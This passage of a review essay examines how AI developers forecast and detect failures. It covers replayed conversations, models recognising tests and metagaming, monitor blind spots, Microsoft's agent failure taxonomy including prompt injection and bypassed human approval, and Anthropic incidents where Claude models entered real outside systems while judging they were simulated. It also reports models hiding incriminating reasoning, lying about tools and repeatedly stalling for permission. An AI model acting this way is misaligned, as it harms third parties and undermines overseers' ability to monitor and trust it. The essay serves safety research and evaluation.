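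Most of the largest errors came from flaws in the simulation. With a perfect simulation, the worst error would have been a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. The researchers suspect the main cause was generating replies with different software from the software that serves ChatGPT's users, a problem they say they have since fixed. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), the safety report for the next model, warns that removing personal details from conversations to protect privacy may also affect the count, by causing the grader to report invented facts where there are none.

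The age of the conversations mattered too. For a typical category, the rate of misbehaviour varied more from week to week under one model than from one model to the next, partly because OpenAI made adjustments after release. The researchers had used conversations from a long period to cover seasonal differences, but concluded that using only recent ones might have worked better.

### Models that recognise a test

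An ordinary test can give the wrong failure rate if the model behaves differently when it is being tested. Suppose a tester writes to the refund agent as "Test Customer" about order 12345 and asks for money back on an item that the policy excludes. An agent that recognises the test may apply the policy strictly, then refund real customers who make the same request. The tester would record a failure rate close to zero, and sending more similar emails would only make that wrong rate look more certain.

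Williams and colleagues measured how easily GPT-5.2 could recognise different tests. They gave complete records to a separate copy of the model and asked it whether each came from a test or from real use. They also searched the model's written reasoning for statements that it was being tested for alignment (behaving as its developers intend), and for *metagaming*, or reasoning about how someone will grade or monitor it.

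| Measure | Real conversations | Replayed conversations | Older tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy of the model calls it a test | 5.4% | 5.1% | 98.9–100% |
| Reasoning mentions an alignment test | 0.018% | 0.007% | 1.2–26.8% (alignment tests only) |
| Reasoning includes metagaming | 0.12% | 0.076% | 0.84–76% |

The copy of the model identified tests largely by obvious clues, such as exam-style questions or a request to put the answer in a file called "solution.py". The real conversations it mistook for tests often came from people trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork. Replay removes most of the artificial clues, because a real person wrote the messages for their own reasons.

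The first row shows what a model can recognise when asked, not whether it would have noticed unprompted or changed its behaviour. The other rows come closer to measuring that, but they count only what the model wrote down. In the alignment tests, the researchers' monitors also judged that such reasoning influenced the model's decisions more than it did in replayed conversations. Together the measures are good evidence that replay reduces this distortion, but they do not show how much of the error in older tests the distortion caused.

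### Replaying agents that use tools

Agents are harder to replay because their actions change things outside the conversation. If the shop replays an email about a broken kettle and lets the new model use the real payment service, the model may send a second refund to someone the shop paid last year. If the shop disconnects the payment service, the agent may get an error message it would never get in normal use.

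Williams and colleagues had a language model imitate the tools on about 120,000 tasks that OpenAI's employees had given to a coding agent. The imitator could be given the original conversation, a copy of the code as it stood at the time, a database of past tool responses, and read-only versions of some network services. Another model then compared a real record with an imitated one and tried to identify the real one. It chose wrongly 11.6 per cent of the time when the imitator had none of this help, and 49.5 per cent of the time when the imitator had all of it, where guessing would give 50 per cent.

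This shows that GPT-5.4, the judge, can mistake the imitation for the real thing. It is weaker evidence that the rates are right, though replaying GPT-5.4 on its own tasks did give rates close to the real ones. The original conversation is also less useful to the imitator when the new agent does something the old one never tried, and new failures may occur in those cases.

Companies that use language models but don't build them can run simpler simulations. *Screen Before You Serve* (2026) describes how the digital bank Nubank tests customer service agents before release in simulated conversations, where any tool that would change a customer's records returns a made-up response. A batch of 100 conversations took less than ten minutes. The simulations revealed failed tool calls and a configuration that lacked the software needed to read tool calls. Most of the engineering work went into connecting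 the simulation to the bank's systems. The paper presents the simulation as a way to help developers choose between versions of an agent, and doesn't claim that it reproduces real use perfectly. The refund agent's owner could expect a similar benefit, since a small batch would reveal a wrong configuration, though it might miss a rare mistake.

### Using public conversations

Outside researchers cannot see OpenAI's private records, so Williams and colleagues also tried the method on WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. Participants got free access to OpenAI's models in exchange for letting researchers publish their conversations. The team replayed 100,000 of these conversations with each of three newer models.

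Predictions based on public conversations were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for those based on recent private conversations. The predictions from public conversations were right about which of two models would do better 63.9 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. An outside auditor could therefore use public conversations to get a rough idea of which failures are common, but would often be wrong about whether a new model was an improvement.

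*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026), a companion study with more models, found that 95 per cent of the forecasts were within a factor of about 11 of the real rate. In six categories connected with agents' work, such as lying about tools or about finishing a task, the errors were about 37 times as large as in the others. People in 2023 mostly had short chats with a model, and two-thirds of the sampled conversations contained no more than two messages from the user.

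Outside auditors usually can't read a model's private reasoning either. When the graders couldn't see it, the average error in the misalignment categories rose only from a factor of 3.6 to 4.0. The error for concealed uncertainty roughly tripled, since it is hard to tell that a model is hiding its doubts without seeing them.

Sheahan and Carroll also used the public conversations to compare 15 models from four companies. Eleven of these models also appeared in a ranking from Petri, an automated test that Anthropic designed to provoke serious misbehaviour, and the two rankings put them in almost the same order. Sheahan and Carroll suggest that ordinary conversations may reveal something about how a model behaves when the stakes are high, or that Petri's overall scores may mostly reflect ordinary faults. They acknowledge that the judge, an OpenAI model, may have favoured its own company's products.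 A second judge gave nearly the same order, but it was also an OpenAI model.

Newer public data would help, if it were clean. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) used a version of WildChat that runs to July 2025, but found huge spikes in the number of daily conversations late in the period. The study used only conversations from before September 2024 for its main results.

### Forecasts since GPT-5.4

OpenAI has continued to publish forecasts but has not yet checked many of them. In April 2026, the GPT-5.5 system card included replay estimates and described the method as experimental and sometimes significantly biased. Three months later, the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) said OpenAI could not fairly check those estimates because it had changed the simulation so much that the forecasts and the real rates were no longer comparable.

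The simulation itself seems to have improved. When OpenAI replayed GPT-5.5 on its own conversations, the median error was a factor of 1.2. That error measures how closely the simulation matches the product, and excludes the error that arises when people change what they ask for.

OpenAI forecast that GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest model in that release, would produce about as much forbidden content overall as GPT-5.5. It expected forbidden sexual content to rise from 0.05 to 0.07 per cent of replies and harmful replies about mental health to fall from 0.03 to 0.02 per cent. These were the only changes that passed its lenient statistical test. The test has a one-in-ten chance of a false alarm in each category, so applying it to ten categories would produce about one false alarm on average even if nothing had changed.

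By September OpenAI was using replay to compare agents. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, in which GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. Such a comparison is easier to get right than an estimate of how often one model will misbehave, because a flaw in the simulation may affect both models equally.

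### Limits on what the methods can forecast

Both methods depend on future use resembling past use. Jones and colleagues drew their test queries and their larger sets from the same source, and they note that real attackers may adapt to the model. Replay has the same weakness when a product changes. If a new model can send emails and the old one could not, the old conversations will contain few requests that lead the new model to email the wrong person. Williams and colleagues warn that their results come from a series of fairly similar models and do not show that replay would work if a model's abilities suddenly expanded.

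Very rare failures are a problem mainly for replay. OpenAI does not expect its method to measure anything that happens less than once in 200,000 messages. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has about a 10 per cent chance of appearing in a replay of one million. Williams and colleagues suggest replaying risky conversations more often and correcting for this afterwards. For example, if the shop replayed angry emails at ten times their normal share, it would count each failure among them as a tenth of a failure. This helps only if the shop has guessed correctly which emails are more likely to cause failures.

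The extrapolation can estimate how often rarer events will occur, but only if the behaviour to measure is specified exactly and the top ten scores are typical of the more extreme scores beyond them. If one unusual kind of email gets past the refund agent nearly every time, but the 1,000 test emails include none of that kind, the straight line will not account for those failures.

Grading is another source of error, and it may get worse. Some graders read the model's reasoning to decide whether a false statement was a lie or a mistake. According to its system card, GPT-6 Astra is less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to include incriminating information in its reasoning. A grader could therefore flag fewer lies from a newer model that lies just as often. The check after release would not reveal this, because it uses the same grader.

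### Can replay find a new kind of failure?

Most of these results concern failures that people had already named. Replay could also reveal an unknown failure, since the new model may respond unexpectedly to an ordinary message. The failure would have to occur during the replay, and the audit would have to detect it.

There is reasonable evidence that new failures occur during replay. Calculator hacking first appeared with GPT-5.1, and Sheahan and Carroll found that GPT-5.1 did it at a similar rate when they replayed public conversations that were more than a year old. The failure came from the new model, so it could appear in replay even if the old conversations did not contain it. But Sheahan and Carroll already had a grader for calculator hacking, so their result does not show that anyone would have noticed it without one.

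There is less evidence about noticing new failures. Williams and colleagues report that their automated audit would have found calculator hacking before GPT-5.1's release. This is a single case, because calculator hacking was the only significant new form of misalignment that they knew of in the ChatGPT conversations they studied. They ran the audit in hindsight, and the behaviour was fairly common, which made it easier to find. They call this evidence limited.

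They also predicted that GPT-5.4 would show no new kind of misalignment more often than about 3 times in 100,000 replies, and an audit of about 700,000 real conversations found none. The calculation behind that threshold assumes that the audit catches every kind of failure that appears at least ten times, which is in doubt. A failure just below the threshold could still happen more than 28,000 times in a billion replies.

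OpenAI ran a more direct test on the monitor that rates misbehaviour by its own coding agents from 0 to 4. The company removed one category at a time from the monitor's instructions, so that a known failure became, in effect, an unknown one. The GPT-5.5 system card reports that, of the cases originally rated 3, the monitor still gave 95 per cent at least a 2, but gave fewer than half a 3. People at OpenAI mainly review cases rated 3 or 4, so more than half of these failures would have fallen below the level that people normally review. OpenAI says it is developing further checks to pass on lower-rated cases that look unusual.

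## What deployed systems revealed that forecasts had missed

People who publish a list of possible failures can test their foresight by later comparing the list with what happened. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) treats this comparison as part of assessing an AI system after release. Microsoft has publicly made such a comparison for AI agents.

### Microsoft's list, a year later

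*Taxonomy of Failure Mode in Agentic AI Systems* (Bryan, Severi and colleagues, April 2025) lists 27 ways in which agents might fail. Microsoft called the list a first iteration. Its AI red team drew on a failure mode and effects analysis of existing agents and ones people expected to build, interviews with outside developers, and results from its own tests. Ten of the failures, such as one agent impersonating another, were new with agents. The other 17 already occurred in other AI systems but seemed more likely or more harmful in agents.

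In June 2026, Microsoft's *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems* described a year of red teaming against deployed agents. The tests confirmed some predictions, disproved others and revealed failures the team had not anticipated.

The forecasts' clearest successes were among the failures that already occurred in other systems. Testers most consistently exploited human approval, the step where a person is supposed to check what an agent is about to do. Bryan and colleagues had expected agents to have fewer of these steps, which would make bypassing one more serious. They had also said that hidden instructions in outside material could be the most significant failure, and a year later these were still the testers' most reliable way into a system. Both predictions covered how much a failure would matter as well as whether it could happen, although the team had already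 tested some agents before making them.

Microsoft does not say which predictions were false, and it describes frequencies in words such as "very high", so readers cannot work out from the update what share of the 27 predictions held up.

### Seven additions

Microsoft added seven categories and gave a reason for each. It did not say which ones it could have foreseen, but a comparison with the 2025 list suggests this division:

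| Added in 2026 | Closest match in 2025 | Likeliest explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Visual attacks on computer-use agents | Hidden instructions in outside material | New technology |
| Abuse of plugins and the Model Context Protocol | Compromised tools | New technology |
| Agentic supply chain compromise | Compromised tools | Mostly new technology |
| Goal hijacking | Agent compromise | Finer distinction |
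| Inter-agent trust escalation | Agent impersonation, incorrect permissions | Finer distinction |
| Session context contamination | Memory poisoning | Oversight |
| Capability and architecture disclosure | None | Oversight |

Computer-use agents, which operate a program's buttons and menus as a person would, moved from research into products during the year, and the Model Context Protocol became the usual way to connect models to outside tools. The newness of this technology only partly excuses the omission, because the red team had set out to cover future agents too. The 2025 paper does cover agents that use screens, since it recommends limiting which parts of a user interface an agent can operate, but it does not separately cover how someone might deceive such an agent through what it sees.

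Missing the finer distinctions was less of a failure of foresight. An agent that claims permissions it does not have combines two problems from the old list. The old remedy was also close to the new one. Bryan and colleagues recommended giving every agent a unique identifier, and Microsoft now recommends one that other agents can verify.

The last two additions are harder to excuse. Agents already worked through long series of steps in 2025, but the list covered corruption of an agent's stored memory and not of the information it gathers during a single session. The team also missed how much worse the effect of disclosure would be in an agent than in a chatbot. People knew that chatbots sometimes reveal their own instructions, which mostly embarrasses the owner, but an agent that reveals which tools it has can help an attacker plan.

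The number of categories is a poor measure of how much the original list covered. The 27 original categories make up 79 per cent of the new total of 34, but some of the seven added categories overlap with old ones, and one category may account for far more failures than another.

All seven additions involve an attacker, perhaps because the people looking were red teamers. Red teamers attack systems, so they are less likely to find out what an agent does wrong when nobody is trying to mislead it. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) catalogues 487 publicly disclosed events, and 92 of them are failures with no attacker. Nearly all of these 92 did real harm. The paper compares its catalogue with InjecAgent, a set of 1,054 tests for agents, and reports that every test involves an attack. An agent could therefore pass them all and still delete a customer's files by mistake.

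### Failures in long runs

According to OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), a model built to work alone for long periods behaved in unwanted ways that the company's evaluations had not caught, so OpenAI paused the limited access it had given its staff.

The company then turned the failures it had seen into new evaluations and trained the model to retain its instructions over long runs. It also added a monitor that follows a whole run, because steps that each look acceptable can together lead to a result the user would never have approved. The monitor can pause the work and prompt the user to review it. Users can also inspect more of what the model has done.

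OpenAI tested the new safeguards by replaying a small set of tasks on which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions than before, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be of low severity. It restored limited access and saw no serious evasion of the safeguards in the following weeks. This is decent evidence that the changes work on the failures that prompted them, but much weaker evidence that they would work on unfamiliar failures, because the replay included only known ones.

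### Learning from users' reactions

A user's annoyance can point to a failure that nobody has written a test for. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes how OpenAI looks for such signs. Without a preset list of failures, a language model reads past ChatGPT conversations from users whose settings allow it and picks out those where the user's mood worsens. It checks whether something ChatGPT did wrong might explain the change, then groups the problems to show which ones recur.

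In one conversation, a user asked ChatGPT for an Excel macro to delete certain data but did not make clear whether to delete whole rows. ChatGPT's macro deleted whole rows, and the user complained that all their data was gone. A reviewer who saw only the code could easily have missed the mistake, because it depended on what the user had meant. In another conversation, ChatGPT ended eight messages in a row by asking permission to continue when it could have taken the next step. One such question is harmless, but the user had lost patience by the eighth.

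Conversations in which the mood worsened were about twice as likely as others to contain a violation of the Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules for how its models should behave. This makes mood a useful but weak clue. If 1 in 100 other conversations contained a violation, about 2 in 100 of those with a worsening mood would, and a person picking from these at random would need to read about 50 to find one. The language model's judgement about why the mood worsened therefore matters. In a separate test, newer models were better at making this judgement than older ones.

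There is less evidence that the method finds new kinds of failure. Most of Sheahan's published examples break rules that OpenAI had already written. The method also detected differences between GPT-4o, GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 that users had already noticed, which is a reasonable check that it works.

The method is also likely to miss failures that please the user. A customer who receives £160 for one £80 kettle has no reason to get upset. The method can miss harm to people outside the conversation for the same reason. In one example, the language model flagged a possible romance scam only because the person writing the messages seemed distressed, which Sheahan calls a fortunate catch.

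### Several known weaknesses at once

Some failures produce no complaints. In July 2026 Anthropic searched the records of 141,006 test runs and found three incidents in which its Claude models had entered other organisations' real computer systems. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the two affected organisations that the company could reach had not noticed. Anthropic started looking only after OpenAI disclosed a similar incident.

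By September, when Anthropic published a fuller assessment, it had found a fourth. All four happened during exercises that asked a model to break into a made-up target. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left them connected. Other conditions contributed, and people had foreseen most of them separately:

| Condition | Had anyone foreseen it? |
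|---|---|
| The test environment was open to the internet | Yes. Bryan and colleagues listed insufficient isolation. |
| The instructions did not say which systems were off limits | Yes. They listed agents with too little direction about what they may do. |
| Models kept pursuing the task when this could harm others | Yes. They listed agents that put a goal before safety, and Anthropic had seen milder cases. |
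| Models explained away signs that a system was real | Partly. Anthropic had seen milder forms of this biased reasoning. |
| The usual safeguards were off | Yes. Anthropic wanted to measure what the models could do without them. |
| The exercise gave mixed signs of being real and had no permitted solution | Apparently not. Anthropic had never tested this combination. |

The importance of each condition varied between incidents. One model identified its target as a real company but treated it as part of the exercise. Another stopped when it identified a system as real.

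Anthropic concludes that these were more severe cases of known problems, not a new kind of misalignment. Listing the problems was evidently not enough to predict how they would combine. A list of 27 categories has 2,925 possible combinations of three, more than any team could test.

Safety engineers call the smallest group of events that must coincide to cause harm a minimal cut set, and the idea helps to show which condition mattered most. Anthropic believes that none of the four incidents would have happened if the exercises had been isolated as intended. But Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5 also took unauthorised actions in a test by the UK AI Security Institute, which had deliberately given it internet access. Checking only for configuration mistakes would therefore not prevent this kind of harm when a model is given internet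 access on purpose.

In its search, Anthropic also counted the runs without such incidents, a figure that incident reports usually lack. The three incidents found in July came from six runs, or about one run in 23,500. The count was incomplete because the search had missed a set of runs with internet access, including the one behind the fourth incident. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million records and found no further incidents as serious.

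The average is a poor guide to what happens when the conditions coincide. When Anthropic recreated them in a simulation, Claude Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82 per cent of runs, and two newer models did so in 31 and 33 per cent. These figures probably overstate the rate in ordinary tests, because an automated tester was trying to provoke bad behaviour. The models that concluded they were in a simulation were also right this time. Still, the difference between 82 per cent and one in 23,500 is too large to ignore. The average was also a poor guide to how the train door's obstacle detector would perform at the hospital stop.

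### What incident records can show

Anthropic could search its own records, but outsiders mostly depend on public databases, which rely heavily on news reports. In *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) sorted 695 incidents from two such databases into 12 failure modes. One is "boundary violation", in which an agent does more than its user thought they had allowed.

All 12 failure modes occurred both when the user took part in every step and when the agent worked largely alone. More independence changed the form of a failure more often than its category. For example, unhealthy dependence can mean growing attached to a chatbot, or no longer watching the road because a car has driven itself well for months. A team that has listed the failures of a simple assistant may therefore have most of the categories it needs for a more independent agent, but it must work out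 the effects again. However, most of the incidents involved less independent systems, which Wang and colleagues acknowledge may have shaped their categories.

They also checked a random sample of 280 of the 2,775 records that their search had passed over, and found 23 more relevant incidents, all of which fitted the existing modes. At that rate the search missed about 228 incidents, or a quarter of the total. The calculation behind the rule of three gives an upper limit of 12 per cent for the share of missed incidents that would need a new mode. A common category is therefore unlikely to be missing, at least among incidents that became public.

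Public records can't show how often agents fail, because nobody counts the uses that go well. They are also a poor guide to how often a failure does harm. Of the 336 records in the main group that Kumar and colleagues analysed, 24 per cent involved real harm, but this figure depends heavily on who reports what. In the full catalogue, only two of the 199 weaknesses that came to light through responsible disclosure, such as a researcher's report to a vendor, had harmed anyone. If a security company published 100 more such findings and none had caused harm, the figure for the main group would fall from 24 to 19 per cent without any agent becoming safer. Leaving out the ten largest sources raises the figure from 24 to 40 per cent.

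Incident databases are also difficult to compare. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) finds that organisations define, categorise and report incidents differently. An agent that almost deletes a database might count as an incident in one collection but not in another.

### Why failures look obvious afterwards

People who know how a failure happened tend to overestimate how easily someone could have predicted it, which psychologists call hindsight bias. The table of conditions behind the Anthropic incidents may reflect this bias. Once we know that a test environment was not isolated, we can easily find "insufficient isolation" on a list of 27 broad categories. Predicting in 2025 which of the 27 would matter in a particular test the following year would have been much harder.

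The training of Claude Mythos 5 shows how a faint signal can look like a clear warning in hindsight. Anthropic trained two versions, one with exercises that rewarded the model for accepting that it could not properly complete a task. The version without the exercises did slightly worse on alignment tests, but the difference was within the usual variation between training runs. Employees also found that version much more usable, so Anthropic chose it. The company now considers leaving out the exercises a mistake based on imperfect information. The slightly worse score stands out to anyone who has read about the incidents, but differences of that size are too common for a company to stop every time it sees one.

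Explanations of a failure can also change. In July Anthropic considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, largely because the models had written that they were in a simulation. It then reran parts of the incidents with altered evidence. Claude Mythos 5 often carried on even when the new evidence made it clearer that the systems were real, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now says it should not have made such strong claims about what a model believed based on what it said. A team that had updated its list of failures in July might have added the network settings but not the model's reasoning.

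Writing down specific forecasts in advance helps protect against hindsight bias. OpenAI did this for GPT-5.4 when it predicted failure rates from replayed conversations. Microsoft's list has a date, but most of its categories are too broad to judge later whether a prediction was right.

### Limited release or fuller analysis

OpenAI argues from its experience that no fixed set of evaluations can anticipate every behaviour. It wants developers to start with a few users, watch closely and be ready to withdraw a model. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) gives some of the reasons: users change their behaviour in response to a system and find uses for it that its designers never intended. If so, extra months of analysis may add little, because some of the information does not exist until people use the system.

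One reason to analyze systems more fully before deploying them is cost. Microsoft describes some protections, such as checks on outside tools and on the identity of other agents, as difficult to add later and substantially cheaper to build in from the start. Another reason is that some harms can't be undone, or fall on people who never chose to use the system. Wang and colleagues cite reports of one agent that deleted a user's entire drive, which withdrawing the agent would not restore, and another that removed a stranger from a gym's waiting list. Anthropic goes further and supports slowing the development of the most advanced AI, partly to give safety research time to catch up.

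Supporters of limited release can reply that a small trial limits the damage, and that designers can withhold dangerous permissions until the trial ends. They can also point out that Anthropic tested its models extensively before release and still did not anticipate the incidents.

Limits and monitors can fail too. Anthropic's models reached outsiders during tests that should have had no contact with the outside world. One of its monitors, which reviews runs afterwards, would have flagged only about 1 per cent of Claude Mythos 5's actions, because the model's written reasoning led the monitor to treat everything as simulated. With the reasoning removed, it flagged about half. Anthropic has since built monitors that can stop a run in progress, and these reliably catch the behaviour in the incidents. But it built them after similar incidents had come to light, so this result does not show how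 well they would catch a new kind of failure.

How much monitoring takes place is also uncertain. *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance* (2026) found no evidence of the monitoring described in the EU's AI Act in 77.1 per cent of the incidents it studied. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the Act's high-risk rules do not apply yet and a news story about an accident may not mention monitoring that did take place. A more persuasive worry is that competition to release products quickly gives companies a reason to expand a trial before learning much from it.

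Both sides would keep the other's method. OpenAI calls testing before release essential, and Microsoft revised its list using a year of tests on deployed agents. They disagree about how much preparation is needed before a system first affects real people. The Anthropic incidents support more preparation, because checking every route to the internet before the tests began might have prevented them without anyone having to predict what the models would do. The case of OpenAI's long-running model better supports limited release, because tests designed for shorter tasks had given too little warning.

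A small trial can also miss rare failures. Testing the refund agent on 1,000 emails will probably reveal a failure that happens once in 100 emails but miss one that happens once in 10,000, so the rarer failure will probably first affect a customer after the trial has ended. For rare failures that do serious harm, the shop has to rely mainly on analysis and on barriers that work whatever the cause.
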